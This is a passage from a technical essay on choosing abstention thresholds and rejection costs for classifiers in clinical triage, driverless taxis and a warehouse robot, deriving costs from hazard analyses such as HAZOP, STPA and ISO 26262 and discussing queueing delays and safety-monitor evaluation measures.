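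But a real system wouldn't know the diagnosis, so it would have to use its own confidence to choose what to withhold. It would therefore withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones than a system that knew the diagnosis. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that models combining several kinds of patient data assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions, so withholding uncertain predictions could worsen performance. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* raises a similar concern about software that helps write treatment guidelines. If its developers tune it to abstain too readily, it could withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care.

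The clinicians were also answering an online survey that took about 20 minutes. On a ward, they would have more reason to be careful, and they could examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. These options might reduce the errors that follow an abstention, but they would also take time.

### The price of handing over a case

The study's error rates can show what goes wrong when a designer takes the rejection cost from clinicians' general performance. Suppose that every treatment error costs 1 and that handing over a case costs nothing except the clinician's errors. The rejection cost is then the clinician's error rate, but there are three candidates for it:

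| Error rate used | Rejection cost | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, over all 135 predictions | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Without AI, on the 28 withheld predictions | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| After an abstention, on the same 28 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The first rate is too low because clinicians found the withheld cases harder than the rest. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, which describes a method for choosing predictions that clinicians can act on directly, warns that the remaining patients include a larger share of difficult cases than a random sample would. A simulation would use the second rate, which leaves out the clinicians' reaction to the abstention.

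With the first rate, a model that was 65 percent sure of its answer would withhold it and hand the case to someone with a 55 percent chance of being right. The 28 predictions in the study were nearly all wrong, so withholding them was correct at any of these rejection costs. Learning to defer, in which a system estimates the expert's error on each case, would avoid the first mistake, but it would avoid the second only if the training data recorded what experts decided after the model abstained.

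The gap widens if missed treatments are worse than unneeded ones, as Jabbour and colleagues suggest they may be in respiratory failure. Suppose that half the patients need the treatment, a missed treatment costs 3 and an unneeded one costs 1. With the error rates from the no-AI cases, the rejection cost is

$$0.5 \times 0.31 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0.40 \times 1 \approx 0.67.$$

With the rates after an abstention, the cost is about 0.84, a quarter higher. Showing the wrong predictions would have cost 0.89. On these assumptions, abstaining is still better, but by much less than a simulation would predict.

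### Triage with a coverage target

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts one of five triage levels from a patient's vital signs, background and main complaint. Its confidence score accounts for missing data and for disagreement between the measurements and the written complaint. If the score is below a threshold, the model defers the patient for further assessment.

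Training penalizes under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage for each level of error. Qiang and colleagues chose this ratio after trying several, not by measuring harm to patients. On one of their two sets of hospital records, raising the ratio from 1 to 3 reduced under-triage from 13.0 to 9.6 percent of patients and increased over-triage from 12.6 to 15.1 percent. At a ratio of 5, the rates were 8.0 and 18.5 percent. Going from 3 to 5 therefore prevented 1.6 under-triages per 100 patients and added 3.4 over-triages, about two for each under-triage prevented. If under-triage is three times as bad, that change would be worthwhile, at least when counting patients and ignoring how many levels each error spans.

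This system assigns no penalty to individual deferrals. The designer sets a target coverage, and training penalises the model for falling below it. When the model triaged 80 percent of patients, under-triage among them fell to 4.7 percent, and the average penalty for triage errors fell from 0.406 to 0.208. Choosing the patients by the model's highest class probability, as Chow's rule would, gave a penalty of 0.315. These results cover only the patients the model triaged, so they don't measure the consequences for the rest.

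It is possible to work out how low that cost would have to be. If the model had answered everyone, the deferred fifth of patients would have contributed

$$0.406 - 0.8 \times 0.208 \approx 0.24$$

to the average penalty, which is 1.2 for each deferred patient. Deferring them is worthwhile only if the nurse's errors and the harm from waiting come to less than 1.2 per patient on the same scale.

The deferred patients are also the ones for whom waiting could be most dangerous, so it would be bad to put them in a low-priority queue for uncertain cases. If the model had answered for every patient, it would have under-triaged 9.6 out of 100. Of those, 3.8 were among the 80 it did answer for and 5.8 were among the 20 it deferred, so about 29 percent of the deferred patients were sicker than the model's best guess indicated.

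### Choosing when to give a diagnosis

An ambulance crew may learn the decisive fact only a few minutes into a conversation. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) train a language model to follow such a conversation and, at regular points, either name a diagnosis or defer until more has been said, which is a version of the stopping problem.

The training rewards favor a correct first diagnosis over never giving one, and never giving one over a wrong first diagnosis. The reward for a correct diagnosis falls as the conversation goes on, first until the estimated point at which the model could reliably have made it, and then further until the end. Diagnosing during the opening exchanges carries a penalty even if the answer is right, because the model usually has too little evidence to do more than guess. A final reward encourages the model to stay correct after its first diagnosis.

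The emergency test set had 60 transcripts of training simulations. The model's first diagnosis was right in 76.7 percent of them, the highest rate among the methods Ge and colleagues trained for comparison. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 86 percent. On average, the model's first correct answer came about a third of the way through the conversation. Once it had given a diagnosis, 16.4 percent of its later outputs were wrong or went back to deferring. On a second test set, of doctor-patient interviews, its first diagnosis was right in 51.2 percent of cases.

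All of the penalties are assumptions. The penalty for delay depends on the fraction of the conversation that has passed, not on minutes or the patient's condition. Waiting through half of a conversation about a minor injury therefore carries the same penalty as waiting through half of one about a stroke. Multiplying the penalty by the measured harm per minute for each condition would be a simple change to the formula, but it would require those measurements.

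### Deferral with a price for review

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) assigns a cost to each review. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, here 90 percent. The method applies this guarantee separately to the rare and common classes, because a single guarantee for both can be met while the classifier misses almost every rare case. The system acts on the label if the set contains exactly one, and a person reviews the case if it contains both or neither.

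They set the cost of a missed positive at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, and try review costs between 0 and 5. They use the same costs for all 15 datasets, only three of which are medical, so a missed oil spill has the same cost as a missed cancer. At a review cost of 0.5, they report an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a rule that never defers and uses the best threshold for the two error costs.

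The size of this saving is doubtful. A summary table in the same paper lists the cost of never deferring as 0.340 instead of 0.510. It lists the cost of the deferral method as only 0.021, although that method sends 71.9 percent of cases to a person. The 0.021 must leave out the cost of review, because reviewing 71.9 percent of cases at 0.5 per review averages 0.36 per case. Including it would bring the total to 0.38, more than the 0.340 for never deferring.

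The main results also assume that the reviewer is always right. Singh and colleagues find that the savings last only if reviewers are wrong less than 18 percent of the time. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study were wrong in 45 percent of their treatment decisions after an abstention. That study involved a different task, and the researchers chose cases that the model got wrong, but it shows that we can't assume an error rate below 18 percent without evidence.

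*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes a hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model makes no prediction when a patient's data look too different from its training data. Its designers tuned this check to favour catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms because they judged the cost of a missed case to be considerably higher. Unless the system shows staff that it has abstained, they could easily mistake the missing alert for a sign of low risk.

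The best measurements available here are the delays that Sax and colleagues measured and the error rates that Jabbour and colleagues measured. Turning either into a rejection cost still requires estimating how much harm each delay or error does.

### When the reviewers are busy

A reviewer's time costs more when other cases are waiting for it. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can handle $\mu$ cases a minute and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

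$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

With a capacity of 10 cases a minute, the average time is 0.2 minutes when 5 cases arrive per minute and 2 minutes when 9.5 arrive. Arrivals slightly less than double, but the average time increases tenfold.

Even this understates the cost of one more rejection, which also delays the cases behind it. The average number of cases in the system is $\lambda W$, and its rate of increase with $\lambda$ gives the total time that an additional case adds for everyone:

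$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu - \lambda)^2}.$$

| Arrivals per minute | Average time per case | Total time added by one more case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 min | 0.4 min |
| 8 | 0.5 min | 2.5 min |
| 9 | 1 min | 10 min |
| 9.5 | 2 min | 40 min |

At 9.5 arrivals a minute, one more case spends 2 minutes in the system on average and delays the other cases by a total of 38 minutes.

Suppose a specialist can review 10 cases an hour, and a model abstains on 10 percent of patients. If 50 patients arrive an hour, the wait and review together take an average of 12 minutes for each withheld case. If 95 arrive, they take two hours, even though the threshold and the difficulty of the cases haven't changed. Above 100 patients an hour, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

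The threshold should therefore fall as the reviewers get busier. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.05 and each hour of waiting costs 0.1. With 5 withheld cases an hour, one more adds 0.4 hours of waiting, so the rejection cost is 0.09 and the threshold is 0.91. With 8, the rejection cost is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.70. With 9, one more case adds 10 hours and the rejection cost is 1.05, which is more than the cost of a wrong answer, so the model should answer every case. In practice, lowering the threshold would send fewer cases to review, which would shorten the queue before it reached that point.

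Seeing the most urgent patients first would reduce the harm from waiting without reducing the total wait. But the triage model has withheld the triage levels needed to order the queue. A hospital could still use the model's uncertain estimate to decide whom the nurse sees first, even if the estimate is not reliable enough to set the triage level.

Overwork can also make reviewers less accurate, which would raise the rejection cost further. Singh and colleagues mention this risk, but their cost model keeps the reviewer's error rate constant. They also write down a queueing model with a penalty for delay, and suggest relaxing the 90 percent guarantee when there are too few reviewers for the deferred cases.

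### A backlog in San Francisco

The simple formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but a single event can make a model unsure about many cases at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The driverless taxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. As Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, a car may also ask a person at the company to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion in some places.

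Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable difficulty with the dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its taxi service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion from the power cut, so the backlog did not cause all of them.

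The waiting also affected people who had not asked for a ride. Waymo told a public hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A rejection cost based only on a passenger's lost time would leave out this harm.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the system had handled smaller power cuts. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The extra context could shorten the queue either by raising a car's confidence that a light is out of order or by lowering the confidence it needs before proceeding.

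## Deriving rejection costs from a hazard analysis

Harms like the delays on Waymo's hotline for emergency services are easy to miss when estimating a rejection cost, and the literature on abstention gives little help in finding them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the cost of a rejection as context-dependent and hard to determine. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the rejection rates instead of using costs.

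Safety engineers already search for harms of this kind with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can reach a condition that may lead to harm. A hazard analysis does not normally produce a rejection cost, but a designer can derive one from it:

1. Name the fallback. Write down exactly what the system does when the classifier gives no answer, including when nobody has planned for it.
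2. List the operating states that change the consequences of the fallback.
3. For each state, ask what follows from no answer, from a wrong answer and from a late one.
4. Estimate the harm in each case on a single scale, leaving out any harm that a correct answer would not have prevented.
5. Divide the rejection cost by the error cost to get the cost ratio.
6. Set the threshold for that state at one minus the ratio.
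7. Record the reasons for every number.

Steps 5 and 6 apply Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the state. Most of the work and most of the possible mistakes are in steps 1 to 4.

### Asking what happens when no answer arrives

Suppose a robot carries goods around a warehouse. When a person is standing ahead, a camera classifier reports which side of the aisle the person is on, and the robot passes on the other side. If the classifier abstains, the robot stops. Neither answer would make it stop, so abstention can be useful here.

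HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, is a method from the chemical industry for finding out what could go wrong with such a system. A team of experts divides the system into parts and describes what each part should do. The team then goes through a list of short guidewords, each of which suggests a departure from the intention. "No" means that the intended thing does not happen at all. For every departure that could be dangerous, the team looks for causes and remedies. Here are four guidewords applied to the robot's classifier:

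| Guideword | Departure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The threshold withholds the answer | The robot stops where it is |
| Other than | The classifier names the wrong side | The robot steers towards the person |
| Late | The answer arrives after the robot has stopped | The robot stands still for a while, then passes |
| Early | The classifier answers before it has a clear view | A wrong answer is more likely |

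The guideword "no" is useful because people tend to assume that a system is safe when it does nothing. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues analyse an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock. Combining "no" with "action" led them to identify an erratic trajectory as a hazard, because currents push the robot off course when it takes no action. They give missing camera data as the cause, but a threshold that withheld the camera's detections could have the same effect even if the camera worked properly. Their remedies include adding a second guidance system that uses sound, and keeping the maximum safe distance while uncertain, which is a better fallback than drifting.

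STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, works backward from the harm. It treats safety as a control problem, so an accident can happen even if no part has broken. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes its four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of what controls what, including people. Third, they identify control actions that could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out why those actions might occur.

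*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. It may be dangerous to provide the action, or not to provide it. The action may also come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Each entry in the analysis names the controller, the action, the type of problem and the context. An entry for the warehouse might read: "The classifier does not provide the person's position while the robot is in a forklift crossing." The context is the operating state, so a completed STPA may already contain much of the list needed for step 2.

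Hong and colleagues give "output validation suppressing correct answers" as an example of an unsafe control action. Output validation checks a model's output before anyone uses it, and a confidence threshold is one such check. They therefore treat a safeguard as a controller that can itself cause harm, which is the right way to treat a reject option. However, the example is one line in a table of definitions. Their worked case is an app that recommends hiking trails, and the action they analyse is developers changing the language model.

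The survey by Qi, Dong and colleagues includes an analysis of emergency braking in which the learned component fails to provide the correct signal. They trace this failure to the design and training of the neural network, such as layers that extract too little information from the input. Even if an engineer fixed all of those problems, the car could still fail to brake because of its threshold. An analyst applying the guideword "late" would also have asked how Uber's one-second delay affected a pedestrian already in the car's path.

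### A correct answer that the threshold blocks

Analysts can also start from the classifier's output and ask how it could contribute to a hazard. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) divides these contributions into four modes, according to whether the output is accurate or in error and whether the developers expected it from testing.

Two of the modes involve accurate outputs, so developers could measure excellent accuracy and still have an unsafe system. If road workers have moved a lane but left traces of the old markings, a lane-keeping system might locate those markings precisely and steer the car into the neighbouring lane. A drone might learn to avoid collisions by banking left, which works well in many situations. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so banking left could be catastrophic.

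An accurate answer that a threshold blocks does not fit well into any of the four modes, because the answer itself is harmless and the danger comes from its absence. Counting the classifier and its threshold as a single component whose output is "no answer" does not resolve this, because Smith and colleagues define a failed output by the size of its error, and a missing answer has no error to measure. The component has also met its specification if that specification requires it to abstain below a certain confidence.

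Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and recommend using it alongside other methods. They mention blocking an output only as a remedy. In their outline of a safety argument, a hazardous output is acceptable if the system masks it whenever it crosses a safety limit. An engineer who used only the four modes could therefore add a threshold to control one hazard without examining the new one it creates. If the list also had a mode for accurate answers that never reach the rest of the system, the analysis would include this hazard. The guideword "no" already covers that mode.

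### The warehouse robot in two states

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing the conditions in which a system will operate into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios. It notes that a robot that moves goods around a warehouse can have a reasonably predictable environment, unlike a self-driving car. Suppose only two states matter for the robot: an open aisle and a crossing that forklifts use.

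The fallback in both is to stop for about ten seconds, until the person has moved. In the open aisle, stopping only delays a delivery, and that delay can serve as the unit of cost. Suppose an injury has a cost of 10,000 units. A wrong answer sends the robot towards the person, but the robot is slow and people usually step aside, so the engineers estimate that one wrong answer in ten causes an injury. The error cost is then 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 units.

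A robot stopped in the crossing is an obstacle. A forklift driver with a raised load may not see it, or may swerve to avoid it. If the chance of an injury is 2 percent, the rejection cost is about 200. A correct answer gets the robot out of the crossing within a couple of seconds, at a risk small enough to ignore.

| | Open aisle | Forklift crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
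| No answer | 1 | 200 |
| Cost ratio | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Threshold | 0.999 | 0.80 |

Suppose the classifier reports a side with a confidence of 0.95. Acting on it has an expected loss of 50 in both states. In the open aisle, the rejection cost is 1, so the robot should stop. In the crossing, the rejection cost is 200, so the robot should act. If the threshold were 0.999 in both places, the robot would stop in front of the forklifts even though the classifier was very probably right, and if it were 0.80 in both, the robot would risk hitting someone in the open aisle to save ten seconds.

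A late answer can be better than either an immediate answer or a full ten-second stop. If the forklift risk is spread evenly over the ten seconds, each second in the crossing adds about 20 to the expected loss. Suppose one more second of camera images would reduce the chance of error from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected loss from a wrong answer would fall from 50 to 10, so waiting one second and then answering would have a total expected loss of 30. Waiting another second in the crossing is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of error by more than 2 percentage points. In the open aisle, where a second adds 0.1 to the expected loss, the threshold is 0.01 percentage points.

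A threshold of 0.80 still allows the robot to move with nearly a one-in-five chance of steering towards a person, because stopping would be worse. Chow's rule selects the less harmful option, which may still be unacceptable. When a hazard analysis produces a threshold this low, the engineers should probably look for a better fallback before accepting it.

Hong and colleagues list four kinds of improvement: preventing the hazard, making it less likely, making it less likely to cause a loss, and reducing the loss. The robot could wait at the entrance until it has a confident answer, which would prevent most stops inside the crossing. A flashing light that halved the risk from forklifts would reduce the rejection cost to 100 and raise the threshold to 0.90. If the robot could reverse out of the crossing with a rejection cost of 10, the threshold would be 0.99. Changing the fallback can therefore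 improve safety much more than fine-tuning the threshold.

### Estimating the harm

The engineers' figures of one in ten and 2 percent are the weakest part of the example. To estimate them, an engineer has to trace what happens between the classifier's output and the injury. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this for automated cars. Failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close by but harmless when it is far away, so the method pairs each driving scenario with the patterns of perception errors that would cause a crash in it, such as missing an oncoming vehicle for several camera frames while waiting to turn left.

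They then break the risk down into how often the scenario occurs, how often the pattern of errors occurs and how often the two together lead to a crash. A designer needs the last of these to set a cost. Engineers can estimate it from simulations of the car's motion, even before choosing a classifier. The template deals mainly with a single severe outcome, a crash, so the designer still has to estimate how bad each kind of crash would be.

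The same approach shows that the cost of a rejection may depend on earlier rejections. If a camera produces ten images a second and the classifier abstains on one, the robot can rely on the answers for the images before and after it. If the classifier abstains on ten in a row, the robot goes a full second without an answer. A constant rejection cost would be too high for isolated rejections or too low for long runs of them. The operating state should therefore include the number of recent abstentions, unless the designer applies the threshold to the whole decision instead of to single images.

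The National Academies also advise much lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm. Like weighting errors by their severity, this is right only if the rejection cost stays the same, and in the forklift crossing it changes.

### Severity classes are ranks

Makers of road vehicles already rate hazards under ISO 26262, an international standard for preventing harm from malfunctions. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) summarises the standard's three ratings. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the hazardous situation, from E0 for almost never to E4 for very frequently. Controllability is an average driver's ability to avoid the harm, from C0 for easily controllable to C3 for difficult or impossible. A lookup table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity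 level (ASIL), which determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

The class numbers do not work as direct inputs to the cost ratio. Suppose the warehouse's engineers rate the injuries from a wrong answer as S3. A stop in the open aisle injures nobody, so it is S0. The ratio is 0/3, which gives a threshold of 1, and the robot would always stop. A stop in the crossing could lead to a fatal forklift accident, so it is also S3. The ratio is then 3/3 and the threshold is 0, so the robot would never stop, however unsure it was.

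If the engineers numbered the same four classes from 1 to 4, the threshold in the open aisle would drop from 1 to 0.75, though nothing in the warehouse had changed. The class numbers only rank injuries by severity, so the engineers can't use them to work out how many minor injuries are as bad as a death. The numbers also leave out how likely the injury is, which alone accounted for the difference between 1,000 and 200 in the crossing. To get a cost, the engineers need a separate estimate of the harm in each class, multiplied by the chance that it happens.

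In *ReSonAte*, a system that estimates risk while a vehicle is operating, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) assign each severity class a maximum acceptable rate, so that catastrophic events have to be rarer than minor ones. This requires no arithmetic on the class numbers. A designer could check the final thresholds against such rates. If the robot would still injure people more often than the maximum rate, the fallback has to change.

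The ASIL does not measure harm either. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard uses a single ASIL to express both how much the risk has to fall and how dependable the safety measures have to be. A hazard can also have a low ASIL simply because the situation is rare, even if the harm there is enormous.

### Exposure cancels once the state is known

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the standard's definition of exposure, which is being in a situation where the failure under analysis could be hazardous. For the robot, this is the chance of being in the forklift crossing. Let that chance be $q$. Counting it in both costs changes nothing, because

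$$\frac{q\,C_r}{q\,C_e} = \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

The mistake is to include the state's frequency in only one of the two costs. Suppose 2 percent of the robot's encounters with people take place in the crossing. An engineer who knows that such stops are rare might multiply 200 by 0.02 and enter a rejection cost of 4, leaving the error cost unchanged. The threshold would then be 0.996, almost the same as in the open aisle, and the hazard analysis would have had almost no effect. Once the robot is in the crossing, how rarely it goes there doesn't matter. Hartsell and colleagues handle this correctly in their risk formulas. They weight each possible state by its probability before a journey, then set that probability to 1 for the current state once the system has identified it.

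The 2 percent chance that a forklift accident injures someone has to stay in the calculation, though. It is the chance of harm given that the robot has stopped in the crossing, and it applies only to the rejection cost. The two figures are easy to confuse because they happen to be equal in this example.

Exposure is still useful for deciding which states to analyse first and for estimating how many injuries to expect in a year. If the robot cannot tell which state it is in, the best single rejection cost is the average weighted by exposure, 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200, or about 5, and the threshold is 0.995. Misidentified states are a separate problem.

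### Controllability when nobody is driving

The cost of a rejection depends partly on controllability, because someone else may prevent the harm. Forklift drivers who notice the robot will usually brake, and the estimate of 2 percent already includes this. If the warehouse replaced the drivers with automatic forklifts that could not detect a small robot, the chance of an accident could be several times as high.

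An automated vehicle may have no driver who could take over, so controllability can generally be expected to be C3, the worst class, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Safety then depends on the fallback. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose rating how well the vehicle can hand over to its fallback and reach a safe condition in time. Their scale runs from T0, a seamless transfer to a backup, to T3, where the fallback often fails or leaves the vehicle in a state that creates an unacceptable new risk. A vehicle that can only stop in its lane might be T2.

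They distinguish the fallback that the designers planned from the one that the vehicle can achieve in a particular place. A truck may have a dependable system for pulling over, but it is of little use if parked cars block the shoulder. If the achievable fallback is rated two or more classes worse than the planned one, they consider the claim invalid for that situation. The first step of the procedure must therefore be repeated for every state, because the same instruction, such as "pull over", can lead to different actions.

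Shinde and colleagues also base the rating on a cautious estimate of how often the fallback succeeds, not on the observed success rate. Suppose the warehouse robot reversed out of the crossing successfully in all of 20 tests. With 95 percent confidence, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent, though more tests would narrow the range. If the robot gets stuck in the crossing the other 14 percent of the time, that adds about 28 to the cost of 10 for reversing, and the threshold drops from 0.99 to about 0.96.

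### Checking and recording the numbers

Different experts will give different answers to these questions. The National Academies suggest having several teams write a system's requirements independently, since agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. Teams could estimate costs the same way. If one team puts the chance of a forklift accident at 1 percent and another at 4 percent, the rejection cost ranges from 100 to 400, and the threshold from 0.90 down to 0.60. The disagreement matters only for answers with a confidence between those thresholds. If the classifier seldom produces such answers, the teams can leave the disagreement unresolved.

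Language models can do some of this work because they are good at producing long lists, from which a person can delete the entries that do not matter. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to list 1,159 hazards for the trail app in a few minutes for under $2, then reduced them to 50 distinct ones under human supervision. One was that the app might recommend trails during dangerous conditions.

They are much worse at judging how serious a hazard is. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 analyses by certified engineers of a single malfunction, in which a vehicle produces drive force when it should not. It gave nine language models the same situations and compared the models' ratings with the engineers'. Most of the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for describing the chain of events. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261,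 on a measure that counts every level equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made some of the most dangerous mistakes more common. The share of hazards needing an ASIL that they rated as requiring no special safety measures rose from 14.9 percent to 41.0 percent. The main causes of error included leaving out important details of the situation and misjudging controllability. Newer models may do better, but a designer should not take a rejection cost from a language model without checking it. Human experts also disagree. Two engineers who reviewed the reference ratings and descriptions agreed on about 90 percent of them, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

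The record should include the fallback, the state, the range and source of each estimate, and what would make the estimate wrong, so that thresholds can be revised when conditions change. Suppose the warehouse later reroutes its forklifts, so that stopping in the old crossing costs only 1. If nobody remembers why the threshold there was 0.80, it may stay in place, and the robot will keep moving at a confidence of 0.85, with an expected loss of 150 instead of 1.

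### Updating the costs while the system runs

A fixed table of thresholds works for a robot with two states, but not for a car whose risks change with the weather, the traffic and the condition of its sensors. Several groups have developed models that estimate such risks during operation, and a designer could use these models to update the rejection costs.

ReSonAte does this with bow-tie diagrams. On the left of the diagram are threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. In the middle is the loss of control that they could cause, such as approaching the pedestrian too fast, and on the right is the resulting harm. Barriers along the way may stop the sequence. If a threat occurs at a rate $R$ and two barriers work with probabilities $b_1(s)$ and $b_2(s)$ in state $s$, the rate of harm is

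$$R\,(1 - b_1(s))(1 - b_2(s)),$$

provided the barriers fail independently. In the car that Hartsell and colleagues simulated, the main driving system was one barrier and emergency braking was the other. Blurred or blocked cameras weakened the driving system, rain weakened the braking, and a failed radar disabled the braking completely.

The ReSonAte paper compares its risk estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs. The changing estimates fitted the data clearly better than a constant rate, even though the constant was calculated from those same runs. ReSonAte tended to overestimate the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its data lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels almost 4 metres in the additional time, so computing the cost of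 delay could increase that cost.

As with the ticket classifier, a designer cannot tell from a rising risk alone which way to move the threshold. Suppose a crash costs 1,000, and emergency braking prevents 95 percent of crashes on a dry road and 80 percent in heavy rain. If an abstention leaves everything to emergency braking, the rejection cost is 50 when dry and 200 in the rain. If a wrong answer overrides emergency braking, an error always costs 1,000, and the threshold should fall from 0.95 to 0.80 in the rain. But if emergency braking also protects against wrong answers, rain quadruples both costs, and the threshold should stay where it is. ReSonAte's overall collision rate would rise in either case. To set a threshold, a model would have to estimate the harm after a wrong answer and the harm after an abstention separately.

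ReSonAte also updates only how likely an event is and leaves estimating its severity to future work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) tracks changes in risk over a system's whole life, starting from a level approved before the system went into service. This approach could help correct a rejection cost that was wrong from the start, whereas ReSonAte is better suited to minute-to-minute changes.

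*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader plan in which a system continually assesses the risk of its situation and its own ability to deal with it. A fault that is dangerous in one situation may be tolerable in another, so the system need not always assume the worst case. The plan also accounts for uncertain perception. For example, vehicles in a convoy could increase the distance between them when their sensors become less reliable.

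None of these works uses its risk estimate to set the threshold at which a classifier abstains. The closest is a rule in ReSonAte that puts the vehicle in a safe state when the estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit, for instance by stopping a car or bringing an underwater vehicle to the surface. This is like abstention by the whole system, but the rule does not compare the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping. Under this rule, the warehouse robot could stop in the forklift crossing because the crossing is dangerous.

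Connecting the two could also count perceptual uncertainty twice. In Schneider and colleagues' plan, uncertain perception raises the estimated risk. The same uncertainty already lowers the classifier's confidence, which Chow's rule compares with the threshold. If it also raised the error cost, the threshold would rise as the confidence fell, and the classifier would withhold answers that it should have given. The risk model should therefore estimate only the harm a wrong answer would cause, while the classifier estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong.

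## Measuring the harm done by rejections

A rejection cost taken from a hazard analysis is an estimate that can be checked by testing the finished system. The usual test scores cannot show whether it is right, because they cover only the images that the classifier answered. Suppose the press guard answers 900 of 1,000 images and gets 9 wrong. Its accuracy on the answered images is 99 percent, whether the 100 rejections led to harmless stops or to crushed hands.

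### What the usual scores leave out

Let $W$ be the number of wrong answers given, $A$ the number of inputs answered and $N$ the number of all inputs. The error rate among the answers, $W/A$, is called the selective risk. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose the generalized risk, $W/N$, for comparing how well different methods prevent undetected errors. It suits that purpose, but it assigns no cost to rejections, so a guard that rejected every image would have a generalized risk of zero. Its coverage, $A/N$, would also be zero, which would reveal the problem. But coverage counts a rejection while the press is idle the same as one in the middle of a stroke. Adding a fixed cost for each rejection, as Chow does, helps only if that cost is right, and the test is supposed to check whether it is.

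Knowing how many of the withheld answers were correct would help. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats withheld answers as missing data. A classifier's score on the inputs it answers does not represent its performance on the rest unless it abstains completely at random, which would defeat the purpose of abstaining. If it always abstains on certain inputs, an outsider who sees only its outputs cannot work out how good the hidden answers were. A developer can record those answers, but the record does not show what the fallback did instead.

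An average can also hide poor results on one group of inputs, as the average loss did for urgent inputs under a constant rejection cost. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that on five image and text datasets, abstention could raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, abstaining more often lowered the accuracy of the remaining answers.

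### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that account for more of the consequences. The measures apply to safety monitors, which are separate components that block a model's outputs when they classify them as unreliable. A confidence threshold is a simple example of a monitor.

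Let $f$ be the model, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ a perfect model. The safety return $R^S(x)$ adds up how safe the system is at each later moment after processing input $x$. The mission return $R^M(x)$ does the same for progress with the task. Over $n$ test inputs, the measures are:

$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\right)$$

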